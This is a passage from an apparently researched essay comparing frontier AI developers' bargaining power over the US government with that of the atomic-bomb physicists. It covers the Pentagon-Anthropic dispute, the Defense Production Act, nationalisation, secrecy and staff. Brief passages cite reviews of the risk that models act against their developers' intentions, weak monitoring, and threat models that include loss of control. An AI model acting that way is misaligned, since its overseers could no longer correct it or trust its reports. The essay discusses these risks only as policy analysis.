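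Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon got unrestricted terms elsewhere. The company probably came closest to changing the government's position at the time of Michael's email of 4 March, when the Pentagon still depended on Claude and seemed willing to sign a compromise. Lin thought the evidence plausibly supported the view that officials would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company. If so, Anthropic had some leverage in early March, but it shrank as the other models came into use.

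### When several suppliers refuse

Competition limits what any one developer can achieve by refusing, but developers could in principle refuse together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three companies' models are worth 10, 9 and 8 units a month to the government, and that an open-weight model it could run itself is worth 5. If only the best company refuses, the government loses 1 unit a month. If the second-best also refuses, the government loses 2, and if all three refuse, it loses 5.

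Most of the leverage therefore depends on the last company willing to sell. That company has the most to gain by accepting, because it would get all the business the others had turned down. OpenAI's deal came within hours of Anthropic's punishment, as one would expect of rivals in this position. A formal agreement to refuse together might also expose the companies to antitrust claims. Open-weight models would limit their leverage even if they all refused.

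The D.C. Circuit's decision makes such an agreement even harder to sustain. Henderson warned that the supplier that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer, since they all train their models to behave in some ways and not others. During the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description fits OpenAI's and xAI's models as well as Claude.

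If the full court reverses the decision, the next developer to refuse will have less to fear from a designation. The developer could still lose the Pentagon's business to competitors, because neither Lin nor Henderson suggested that the Pentagon must buy from a company whose terms it dislikes.

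## Could the state take over frontier AI as it took over atomic energy?

A government that dislikes its suppliers' terms can also try to take the whole technology out of private hands, as the United States did with atomic energy in August 1946. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made it illegal for anyone but the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to own a plant that could produce fissionable material in quantity. Fissionable material meant plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the AEC judged capable of releasing substantial energy in a chain reaction. All such material in the country became the AEC's property, including any made later, and after sixty days nobody could possess it without the AEC's permission.

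The Act allowed some private activity. Researchers could own facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Miners could own uranium ore but needed a licence to transfer it once it was out of the ground. Companies could run the AEC's plants under contract, as they had run the Army's, but had to accept frequent inspections.

Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material. It promised to compensate existing patent holders and required inventors to report new discoveries in the field to the AEC. Inventors could therefore no longer bargain with the state by withholding a licence.

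Five civilians, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, ran the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not mention the use of nuclear weapons (The President and the Bomb, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*), but it let the president order the AEC to deliver them to the armed forces. The General Advisory Committee, which the Act also created, could only advise.

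At first, the AEC could license devices that used atomic energy only if they did not also produce fissionable material. This ruled out ordinary uranium reactors, which make plutonium as they run. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies with a new law in 1954. Under *42 USC 2061*, the AEC remained the exclusive owner of production facilities, except those it licensed. The state still owned the fuel, since the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* had a section on government ownership of nuclear material. Congress did not remove the rule that kept title to material in licensed plants with the United States until 1964, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The 1964 law expressly preserved the AEC's powers to regulate the material and the plants.

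### Why the takeover of 1946 was easy

The government hardly had to take anything from private owners. The Act required the president to transfer to the AEC what federal agencies already owned, including the bombs, plants, technical information, patents and contracts, most of which came from the Army. The University of California and the industrial contractors had never owned these assets, and no company had private customers for plutonium, so they had no property or private plutonium business to lose.

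Officials had also begun planning the government's postwar role in 1944, before there was a bomb. A committee under the physicist Richard Tolman recommended a peacetime version of the wartime research agency, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

The state would start with almost none of the property used to develop frontier AI. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. At their recent valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI would together cost $2.75 trillion, more than a thousand times what the Manhattan Project cost during the war, before adjusting for inflation. Google DeepMind would be more awkward to acquire, because it is part of a search and advertising business that the government has no obvious reason to buy.

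Some advocates of nationalization oppose compensating the owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. When readers took this as a call for a bailout, he replied with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), whose subtitle proposes giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". Congress could pass such a law, but the courts would be very unlikely to accept $20 as just compensation.

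### What a takeover would have to reach

For a takeover to work, the state would need the model weights, the compute, the staff and a research programme that keeps producing better models, not just the companies' shares.

| What the state needs | The bomb in 1946 | Frontier AI in 2026 | Strongest existing power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished product | The government owned the bombs | Developers own the weights | Orders to supply a model under the Defense Production Act |
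| Production plant | The government owned Oak Ridge and Hanford | Developers and cloud companies own the compute | Allocation of services and facilities under the same law |
| Staff | Contractors employed them, and they could leave | Companies employ them, and they can leave | Contracts and orders that bind the employer, but not the individual |
| Continuing research | The government paid for nearly all of it | Customers and investors pay for it | Orders to develop new technology, which lawyers dispute |

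Model weights are easier to take than plutonium in one way, because a copy is as good as the original. But taking a copy wouldn't give the state a monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made private possession of fissionable material illegal. To get the same control over a model, officials would have to stop the developer from running it, which would cut off every business that had built products on it.

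Compute more closely resembles the atomic plants, since it is expensive, hard to hide and controlled by few organisations. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Some of those manufacturers are abroad and not bound by American orders, but most of the chips that Anthropic and OpenAI use are already in American data centres.

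The government might therefore control frontier AI without taking over a developer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a president could use the Defense Production Act to monopolise the necessary compute. Nobody outside a government project could then train a frontier model. She thinks a literal reading of the law appears to allow this, but notes that the feasibility of doing so is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

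The staff would be the hardest part of an AI company for the state to take over, because no ordinary law lets officials order a researcher to keep working. Groves had the same difficulty in 1943, which is why he accepted a civilian laboratory. After the war, many of the physicists went back to their universities, but the government still had the plants and bomb designs, which kept their value. If a government seized an AI model but lost the people who made it, competitors could surpass that model within a year.

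### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February, comes closest to providing the powers in the table. The original 1950 version also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. A president can't easily requisition property without authorization from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him any.

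The remaining powers are mostly in Title I of the Act, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein analysed during the dispute in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). Title I lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', and officials do this regularly, including for software. It also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. Officials used the allocation power in the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium. They have barely used it since, so nobody knows how broadly the courts would let the government use it.

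Lawyers disagree about whether the government can demand a product that a company doesn't already sell. Several agencies have said it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. Commerce Department rules also let companies reject orders for things they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

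This matters when the government wants a model without the developer's limits on its use. Officials would argue that the weights would be the same and only the terms of sale would change. The developer would answer that its limits are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell the unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favours the government, but he quotes another specialist, Charlie Bullock, who says neither argument is "a slam dunk".

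The government would have a weaker case for making a developer retrain a model to remove its refusals, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Officials could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. The FBI relied on a weaker law, so the comparison is imperfect. A developer could also argue that the First Amendment protects training a model as a form of expression, which the Supreme Court has not settled.

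A further condition could matter more than any of these. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is "scarce and critical", and that the country's defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. If courts applied that test to AI models, the government would struggle to meet it while several companies offered similar models. It could meet the test much more easily for a developer with no close rival, so the law would be most useful against the developer with the most leverage.

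Refusing to obey an order under the Act is a crime. Rozenshtein therefore expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which the court can do within days. He adds that officials may not need to win in court if the threat alone changes the company's behaviour, though it did not change Anthropic's.

The Act's future is uncertain too. In August the Congressional Research Service reported that most of the Act's powers would lapse on 30 September 2026. By 18 September the date had moved to December, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). President Trump says the Act and other existing laws let him deal with threats from AI, but the experts Phillips cites warn that nobody has tested these laws against frontier models.

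A House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and restrict Title I to declared emergencies. These include national emergencies declared by the president, so the president could meet the condition for using Title I by declaring one.

Politicians and analysts with different political views object to stretching the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that even President Biden went too far when he used it to make AI companies report on their models. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed it to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). These objections have not stopped presidents so far. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have used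 an ever wider definition of national defence to make the law a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

### From voluntary review to a national project

Current American policy is far from seizure. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developers agree. He had postponed an earlier ceremony because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's lead, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). The order promises to "work closely with industry" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

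The Defense Production Act also provides for voluntary agreements. The Pentagon wants to use these to let defence suppliers discuss shared problems and, as the official in charge put it, "essentially collude" (Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). Officials could try something similar with AI developers, for example to coordinate on security. That would bring the companies closer to the state, but it would also let them talk to one another, which they would need to do before they could refuse anything together.

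The federal government could also become a part-owner of AI developers. It now holds shares in 40 companies, and *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen 2026) describes these stakes as bids for control with no exit strategy. A minority stake would buy less control at the leading AI developers than at most companies, because OpenAI's foundation chooses its directors and Anthropic's trust and founders choose theirs. But it would give officials a financial reason to protect the company, and perhaps access to its internal discussions.

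Researchers have proposed more ambitious arrangements. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would start with a pilot project, expand if that went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects at heavily secured sites. Belfield argues that this partnership would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one country or by big technology companies, and that access to scarce chips would give companies a reason to join.

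Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "US National Project" in which the government would race to build advanced AI and use it to control AI development worldwide. The government might nationalise the developers, start its own project or form a partnership. It could offer companies money, compute and help with security, or compel them under Title I. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. They think the project would be unacceptably dangerous and list seven ways it could fail, including war, loss of control over the AI and an authoritarian seizure of power. They also object to the present arrangement, because they have seen no credible account of how lightly regulated private development could remain stable.

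Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single state project safer if it happens, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise development. Her most relevant proposal is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. With a similar veto, the GAC could have stopped the hydrogen bomb. So a state takeover would not necessarily leave AI researchers as weak as the physicists were, but they would depend on Congress to give them a veto and on the president to respect it.

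### A private company with the first atomic bombs

Torenberg uses a thought experiment to argue about who should control such a technology. In it, Oppenheimer's private company, McBombalds, offers Truman the first atomic bombs. The details are closer to the Anthropic dispute than to 1945. McBombalds is a venture-backed business that also sells fast food. It offers the government only "conditional access" and will not authorise all lawful military uses, but it can turn off the safety switch on the bombs it keeps for itself.

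His argument needs four premises:

1. AI is comparable in importance to nuclear weapons, as he takes Amodei to believe.
2. A private company already has such a technology, and others may have it soon.
3. The remaining question is whom to trust with its military use.
4. Anyone who would not trust the US government has to explain why someone else deserves the power.

Torenberg's employer, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, so it has money at stake in how the government treats Anthropic and its competitors. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks building a technology entitles the builder to decide how a democracy defends itself.

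But the comparison leaves out most of what AI developers sell. The atomic bomb was useful only as a weapon, while companies use the same AI models to write software, answer customers and do research. AI could be as consequential as the bomb and still be a different kind of product. Armies can't fight without electricity or steel, yet the American government mostly buys both from private suppliers and keeps particular weapon designs secret.

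McBombalds is also the only supplier, so its conditions determine whether Truman gets a bomb he can use. Anthropic had competitors, and it couldn't switch off the military's copies.

Torenberg treats the government as one decision-maker, but Anthropic was able to challenge the executive in court. In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the government's action would not hold up in court, but they were right about only one of the two designations. Congress could also make the decision. Rozenshtein argues that legislators should set the rules for military AI, not the Pentagon or Anthropic. This meets Torenberg's demand for an alternative, because it would let elected representatives limit a president without giving a company the final say.

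A state monopoly could be dangerous because too few people would control something powerful, which is the danger Torenberg sees in a private one. If a government owned the only frontier models and used them for mass surveillance, no supplier could object. Adam Thierer opposes both state control and state ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he treats demands for them as recurring with every major new technology.

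These replies assume that AI has several suppliers and is mainly a civilian product. If one developer had a system that could decide a war, and nobody else could match it for years, Torenberg's question would be much harder to avoid.

### Is nationalisation inevitable?

Explosives, aircraft, computers and the internet all became essential to armed forces, and the American government remained mostly a customer and regulator. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain the state owned. Some people who expect AI to transform military power think a government takeover will follow almost automatically, but this history makes that doubtful.

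The state could take over atomic energy partly because fissionable material was the hardest part of a bomb to make and a natural place to take control. AI may have a similar bottleneck in the largest clusters of chips and the model weights they produce, and this is the best argument for expecting a takeover. But those clusters also serve ordinary businesses. A government that waits until a model has obvious military importance may also find that rivals and open-weight developers are close behind, in which case seizing the leading company would give it an advantage but not a monopoly.

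Nationalisation is a serious threat mainly to a developer that the state can't replace, and it limits what even that developer can demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's refusal to cooperate would cost the government 480 units, and that a takeover would cost 200 in compensation, litigation and lost staff. The government would then do better to take over than to grant any concession worth more than 200. If a close rival reduced the cost of the refusal to 12, the government would use the rival instead.

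A developer can make a takeover harder by having staff who would resign, powerful shareholders, and customers who would suffer from it. Congress could quickly make a takeover easier by passing a law in advance that gives the president clear authority and settles how to calculate compensation.

Private ownership thus lasts only as long as the state tolerates it, but ending it would take Congress and the courts as well as the president. AI developers are therefore much better protected than the physicists at Los Alamos, which the government already owned. A developer with time to sue, and to find allies among its investors and customers, may outlast a hostile administration.

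The Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it seizes, but gives the former owners no say in how that property is used. This protects investors better than it protects anyone hoping to influence how governments use AI. Congress could also remove a developer's influence over military use without taking over the company, by requiring companies that supply the armed forces to permit any lawful use of their models. A developer could still refuse to sell to the military, unless Congress also made supplying it a condition of operating.

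## Does secrecy strengthen or weaken the builders?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government control of information about the bomb as well as the plants and the fuel. Controlling the information slowed anyone trying to copy the physicists' work, and it let officials decide which physicists could talk about the bomb, and to whom. AI developers keep secrets too, but so far they have mostly decided for themselves what to hide.

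### How the physicists lost control of their secrets

The physicists began keeping secrets before the government asked them to. In 1939 refugee scientists in the United States tried to organise a voluntary halt to papers on uranium fission, but their American colleagues did not agree at first. In April 1940, with Europe at war, a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most of them to hold such papers back, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. When Szilard threatened to publish that spring, scientists were still deciding for themselves what to withhold.

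That ended in June 1940, when the Uranium Committee came under a new federal research agency that followed the armed forces' rules. The agency classified sensitive material, required a security clearance for every employee, and imposed compartmentalisation, telling each person only what his job required.

Groves later enforced this rule across the Manhattan Project. It limited what any one spy could learn, but it also made collective dissent very difficult. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know that they were enriching uranium, so they could hardly object to making a bomb. Scientists needed permission to discuss their work with people at other sites. Oppenheimer won an exception for discussion inside Los Alamos, but he would not let Szilard's July 1945 petition circulate there. After Hiroshima, Szilard asked to publish the petition, and the Army refused.

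According to Atomic Archive, Bush and Conant urged Stimson in September 1944 to release selected information about the project because they thought a free country could not keep the secret for long. The Army released such information on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, in a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth.

The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission and described in general terms how the plants worked. It left out the design of the bombs and most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Groves had commissioned it partly to keep people quiet. Thousands of scientists would soon go home and face questions, and they could discuss only what was in the report. The Soviet Union printed about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation. The Army's first printing had mentioned that fission products can "poison" a reactor. A later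 American edition dropped that sentence, but the Soviet translation included it.

The Atomic Energy Act then created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the AEC chose to release. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whereas ordinary military information becomes secret when an official classifies it. On a literal reading, a physicist who had never worked for the government and thought of a new bomb design at home would have no right to tell anyone about it.

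The courts have never settled whether the government can go that far. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the design from interviews and unclassified sources. After a newspaper published similar information, the government dropped its case.

### What the secrecy achieved

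The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test in New Mexico. Bush and Conant had estimated the timing much more accurately than Groves, who had suggested that the Soviets might need as long as twenty years, or the CIA, which in July 1949 still thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British scientists, had passed on the design. Historians generally think that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. But it also had to find uranium and build reactors, which took most of the four years between Nagasaki and its first test. Better secrecy might therefore have prolonged the American monopoly somewhat, but it couldn't have made it permanent.

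Any time that secrecy gained benefited the American government rather than the physicists. They could not lawfully have worked for a foreign government, so keeping foreigners ignorant did not improve the physicists' bargaining position at home. Secrecy also did not make them harder to replace, because the government owned the reports at Los Alamos and could show them to any physicist it cleared, including the new staff at Livermore.

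### Oppenheimer's clearance, 1943 and 1954

Officials' power to decide who could see secrets affected the physicists much more. Oppenheimer needed a clearance to direct Los Alamos, but he had given money to causes the Communist Party supported, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former members. On 29 June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash suggested replacing him, training a successor, or warning him and assigning two bodyguards who would also watch him.

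In July Groves ordered officials to clear Oppenheimer without delay, "irrespective of the information which you have", because he was "absolutely essential to the project."

Eleven years later the government used much of the same information against him. Oppenheimer had left the GAC in 1952 but remained an AEC consultant. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman and an old opponent, offered to let him resign quietly, but Oppenheimer asked for a hearing.

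A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in private in April and May 1954. The FBI had been listening to his conversations with his lawyers. The lawyers had no clearances, so they had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. Groves, who had overruled his own security officers to clear Oppenheimer in 1943, said he would not clear him under the 1954 rules.

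The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June the AEC's commissioners agreed, four to one, with Henry Smyth, who had written the Army's report, dissenting. Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the AEC could have ended his work for it by waiting. Ruling against him also made it very hard for any other part of the government to consult him.

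The anticommunism of the period, Oppenheimer's personal enemies, his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and his admission that he had once lied to security officers all help explain the result. But most of the facts in his file were old, and by 1954 the government no longer needed him as it had in 1943, when he was hard to replace.

The Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance without accusing him of a crime or stopping him from speaking in public. He went on lecturing and running a research institute in Princeton, but he could no longer see the designs, intelligence and war plans he would have needed to challenge official claims about them. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

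### What AI developers publish

AI's methods were largely public until the early 2020s, and people often cite that openness as a difference from the bomb. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and in 2020 OpenAI described the size and training of GPT-3 in some detail. In March 2023 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and methods, citing competition and safety.

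Interconnects wrote soon afterwards that Google was absorbing research projects into its main commercial model and that companies had become much more reluctant to share new ideas. People inside the companies were trying to track how long their ideas took to reach academics and open-source developers. Estimates ranged from zero to 18 months.

In 2025 and 2026 the leading American developers have published safety tests, some research on how models work internally, and a good deal of what their models discover. They mostly withhold the weights, the training data and the details of how they train their best models. Chinese developers have been more open. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model with a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason.

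The companies also have unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers one called Model 2. In mid-July this was the company's most capable model, slightly better overall than Mythos 5, and only Anthropic could use it. So the early methods are public, but the current ones are mostly secret, and outsiders may not know how good the best model is.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

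The lag between closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how well these secrets protect a developer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag in days. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

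On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

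Other measures show a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its own index from January to May 2026. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may be a better guide for a government with unusual tasks.

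These figures leave out unreleased models, which Raschka acknowledges may have reached the same scores earlier. If a company has a private model two months ahead of its public one, an open-weight model that is 93 days behind the public model is about five months behind the private one. Even ten months is much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union needed to catch up. Secrecy probably explains only part of the lag, since open-weight developers often have less compute, much as the Soviet Union lacked uranium.

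Independent discovery is an even greater problem than theft for a company trying to protect its lead. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

### Trade secrets and state secrets

| | Classified information | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to keep secret | Government officials | The company |
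| Who has to stay silent | People with clearances and, for Restricted Data, perhaps anyone | Mainly employees and partners who have signed contracts |
| Usual penalty for talking | Loss of clearance or prison | Dismissal or a lawsuit, with prison possible for theft |
| If someone else works it out | Restricted Data stays secret | The other person may use or publish it |

Leverage requires having something to withhold, and an AI company can withhold its trade secrets from the government. The physicists had nothing comparable after 1940, because the government already owned their reports. Because of compartmentalisation, Groves even knew more about the whole project than almost any scientist on it.

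With AI, a company can know more than its government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind code-breaking. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The NSA specialises in code-breaking and employs a great many mathematicians, but it was learning about these advances from commercial suppliers.

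This kind of knowledge is hard to use as leverage, because a government won't miss something it has never heard of, and a company can't explain a discovery without giving it away. The companies' warning did influence the government, which issued public advice to replace vulnerable encryption sooner than they expected. The method that produced a discovery gives a developer more lasting leverage, because the government would still need the developer for the next one.

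### What outsiders can check

Trade secrecy also lets a company decide how much evidence the public sees. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risk that its models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

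The reviewers had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still had only Anthropic's written account, so they could test its reasoning but not check most of the facts. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither.

Anthropic gave METR much more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep rival developers from learning anything that would speed up their own work. That reason is plausible, but the redactions meant the public had to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

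Anthropic's public report left out details that mattered. It put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that the company had plausibly exceeded two overall, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

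METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could have done that in 1945. But an outside reviewer still needs the company's permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord President Trump and six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Companies can leave the accord because it is voluntary.

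VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than anyone had publicly acknowledged, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished its rules for evaluating models by a 1 August deadline but would not disclose them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that large companies got to read the rules while most open-source developers did not. If so, the state's secrecy is helping the big developers stay ahead of smaller rivals, which it never did for the Manhattan Project physicists.

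### Can employees speak?

An AI company can bind its employees with confidentiality agreements, but the law limits what these agreements can forbid. A 2016 federal law lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

California went further with a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. If they reasonably believe their employer's work creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, they can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employer may not punish them or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered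 breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

These protections are much stronger than anything the Chicago scientists had, but they are narrow. California's special protection leaves out researchers who do not work on safety incidents, although general employment law may give them some protection. It covers reports to officials and managers, but not interviews with journalists. An employee who thinks a lawful military contract is wrong would get little help from either law.

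Whistleblower protections weaken a company's control over what the government knows, making it harder for the company to exaggerate or hide what its models can do. They may also give employees some influence, since officials could act on their reports.

### The NSA's proposed rules

The state is now trying to extend its own secrecy to part of the companies' work. On 2 December, three American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not identify the encryption and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The government had already asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China might steal it.

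The NSA is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work with AI, and limits on what commercial users can do, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The agency would also get a "first look" at findings. Constantin (2026) writes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused the work. VandeHei had reported a day earlier that it was unclear whether all of them had complied.

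A clearance requirement would let officials remove an AI researcher from the work without proving wrongdoing, as they could with Oppenheimer. A cleared researcher also could not take classified findings to California's attorney general, so the new state protections would be useless for that part of the job.

Secrecy already seems to be affecting people outside the companies. Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that the cryptographers who know about the discoveries are sworn to secrecy. They badly want to stay informed about the most important event in their field during their careers, and they risk losing that access if they speak, so officials do not have to threaten them with prison.

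The NSA would be on weaker legal ground than the AEC was. Restricted Data covers nuclear weapons and materials, and Congress has created no equivalent for mathematics. Around 1980 the NSA encouraged academic cryptographers to submit papers for review before publication, but review was voluntary and the field continued to develop in public. Soghoian argues that telling AI companies to stop this research will not work either. If a model as good as last summer's best can find such weaknesses, open-weight models may soon find them too, given enough compute.

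### Slower rivals or control over speech

For AI developers today, the effect on rivals matters more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's model is worth 10 units a month to the government and the next-best model 8, and that secrecy doubles the time the rival needs to catch up, from two months to four. The government's loss from a refusal rises from (10 − 8) × 2 = 4 units to (10 − 8) × 4 = 8. Secrecy doubles the developer's leverage, but 8 units is still far less than the 480 a government would lose if it had no other supplier for four years.

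The developer has to keep making new discoveries to keep even that much, because rivals will find the old ones independently, hire people who know them, or train their own models on the answers the developer sells. Secrecy could protect a developer for longer if its private models sped up its research much more than its rivals' models sped up theirs. Anthropic's redactions suggest it takes this possibility seriously, but a roughly twofold speed-up would add little to its lead if competitors had one too.

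Limits on what the physicists could say weakened them more than having slower rivals helped them, and those limits lasted much longer than the American monopoly. The Soviet Union ended the monopoly in four years, but the legal category of Restricted Data still exists in American law eighty years later. The NSA's proposed rules cover only a small part of what AI companies do, and a company that lost access to that work would still have its other customers. But if Congress wrote such rules into law, they could easily outlast the technical lead of every company now subject to them.

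## Are frontier AI skills as hard to replace as bomb physics was?

The government could show the Los Alamos reports to any physicist it cleared, but it still needed enough physicists. Smyth had become an AEC commissioner, and in December 1950, six months into the Korean War, he warned American scientists that there were too few in a speech titled "The Stockpiling and Rationing of Scientific Manpower". The AEC and its contractors already employed as many physicists as the whole country had in 1920.

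The United States had trained almost no scientists between 1941 and 1946, and it could not quickly make up the loss. Smyth estimated that a scientist needed at least four years of specialised training, and that many needed ten to fifteen years of training and experience. He suggested moving most of the physicists in the television industry and most of the chemists in cosmetics to work that mattered more for the country's survival. But he expected this to produce few of the senior people who were hardest to find, those who could direct new weapons research.

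Wartime recruitment had made the shortage worse. Smyth compared this recruitment to a chain letter, because the first members of a project brought in people they knew, who then brought in their friends and former students. Projects that started early got the best people, and later ones struggled to find staff.

### Smyth's Scientific Service Corps

Smyth proposed a civilian Scientific Service Corps, without ranks or uniforms, that every trained scientist of military age would have to join. A Scientific Manpower Board, answering to the president rather than the Defense Department, could move members between projects, send them back to universities, assign them to the armed forces or keep them out. Its role for older scientists would be only advisory. A separate corps would enrol science students from their first year of college through graduate school.

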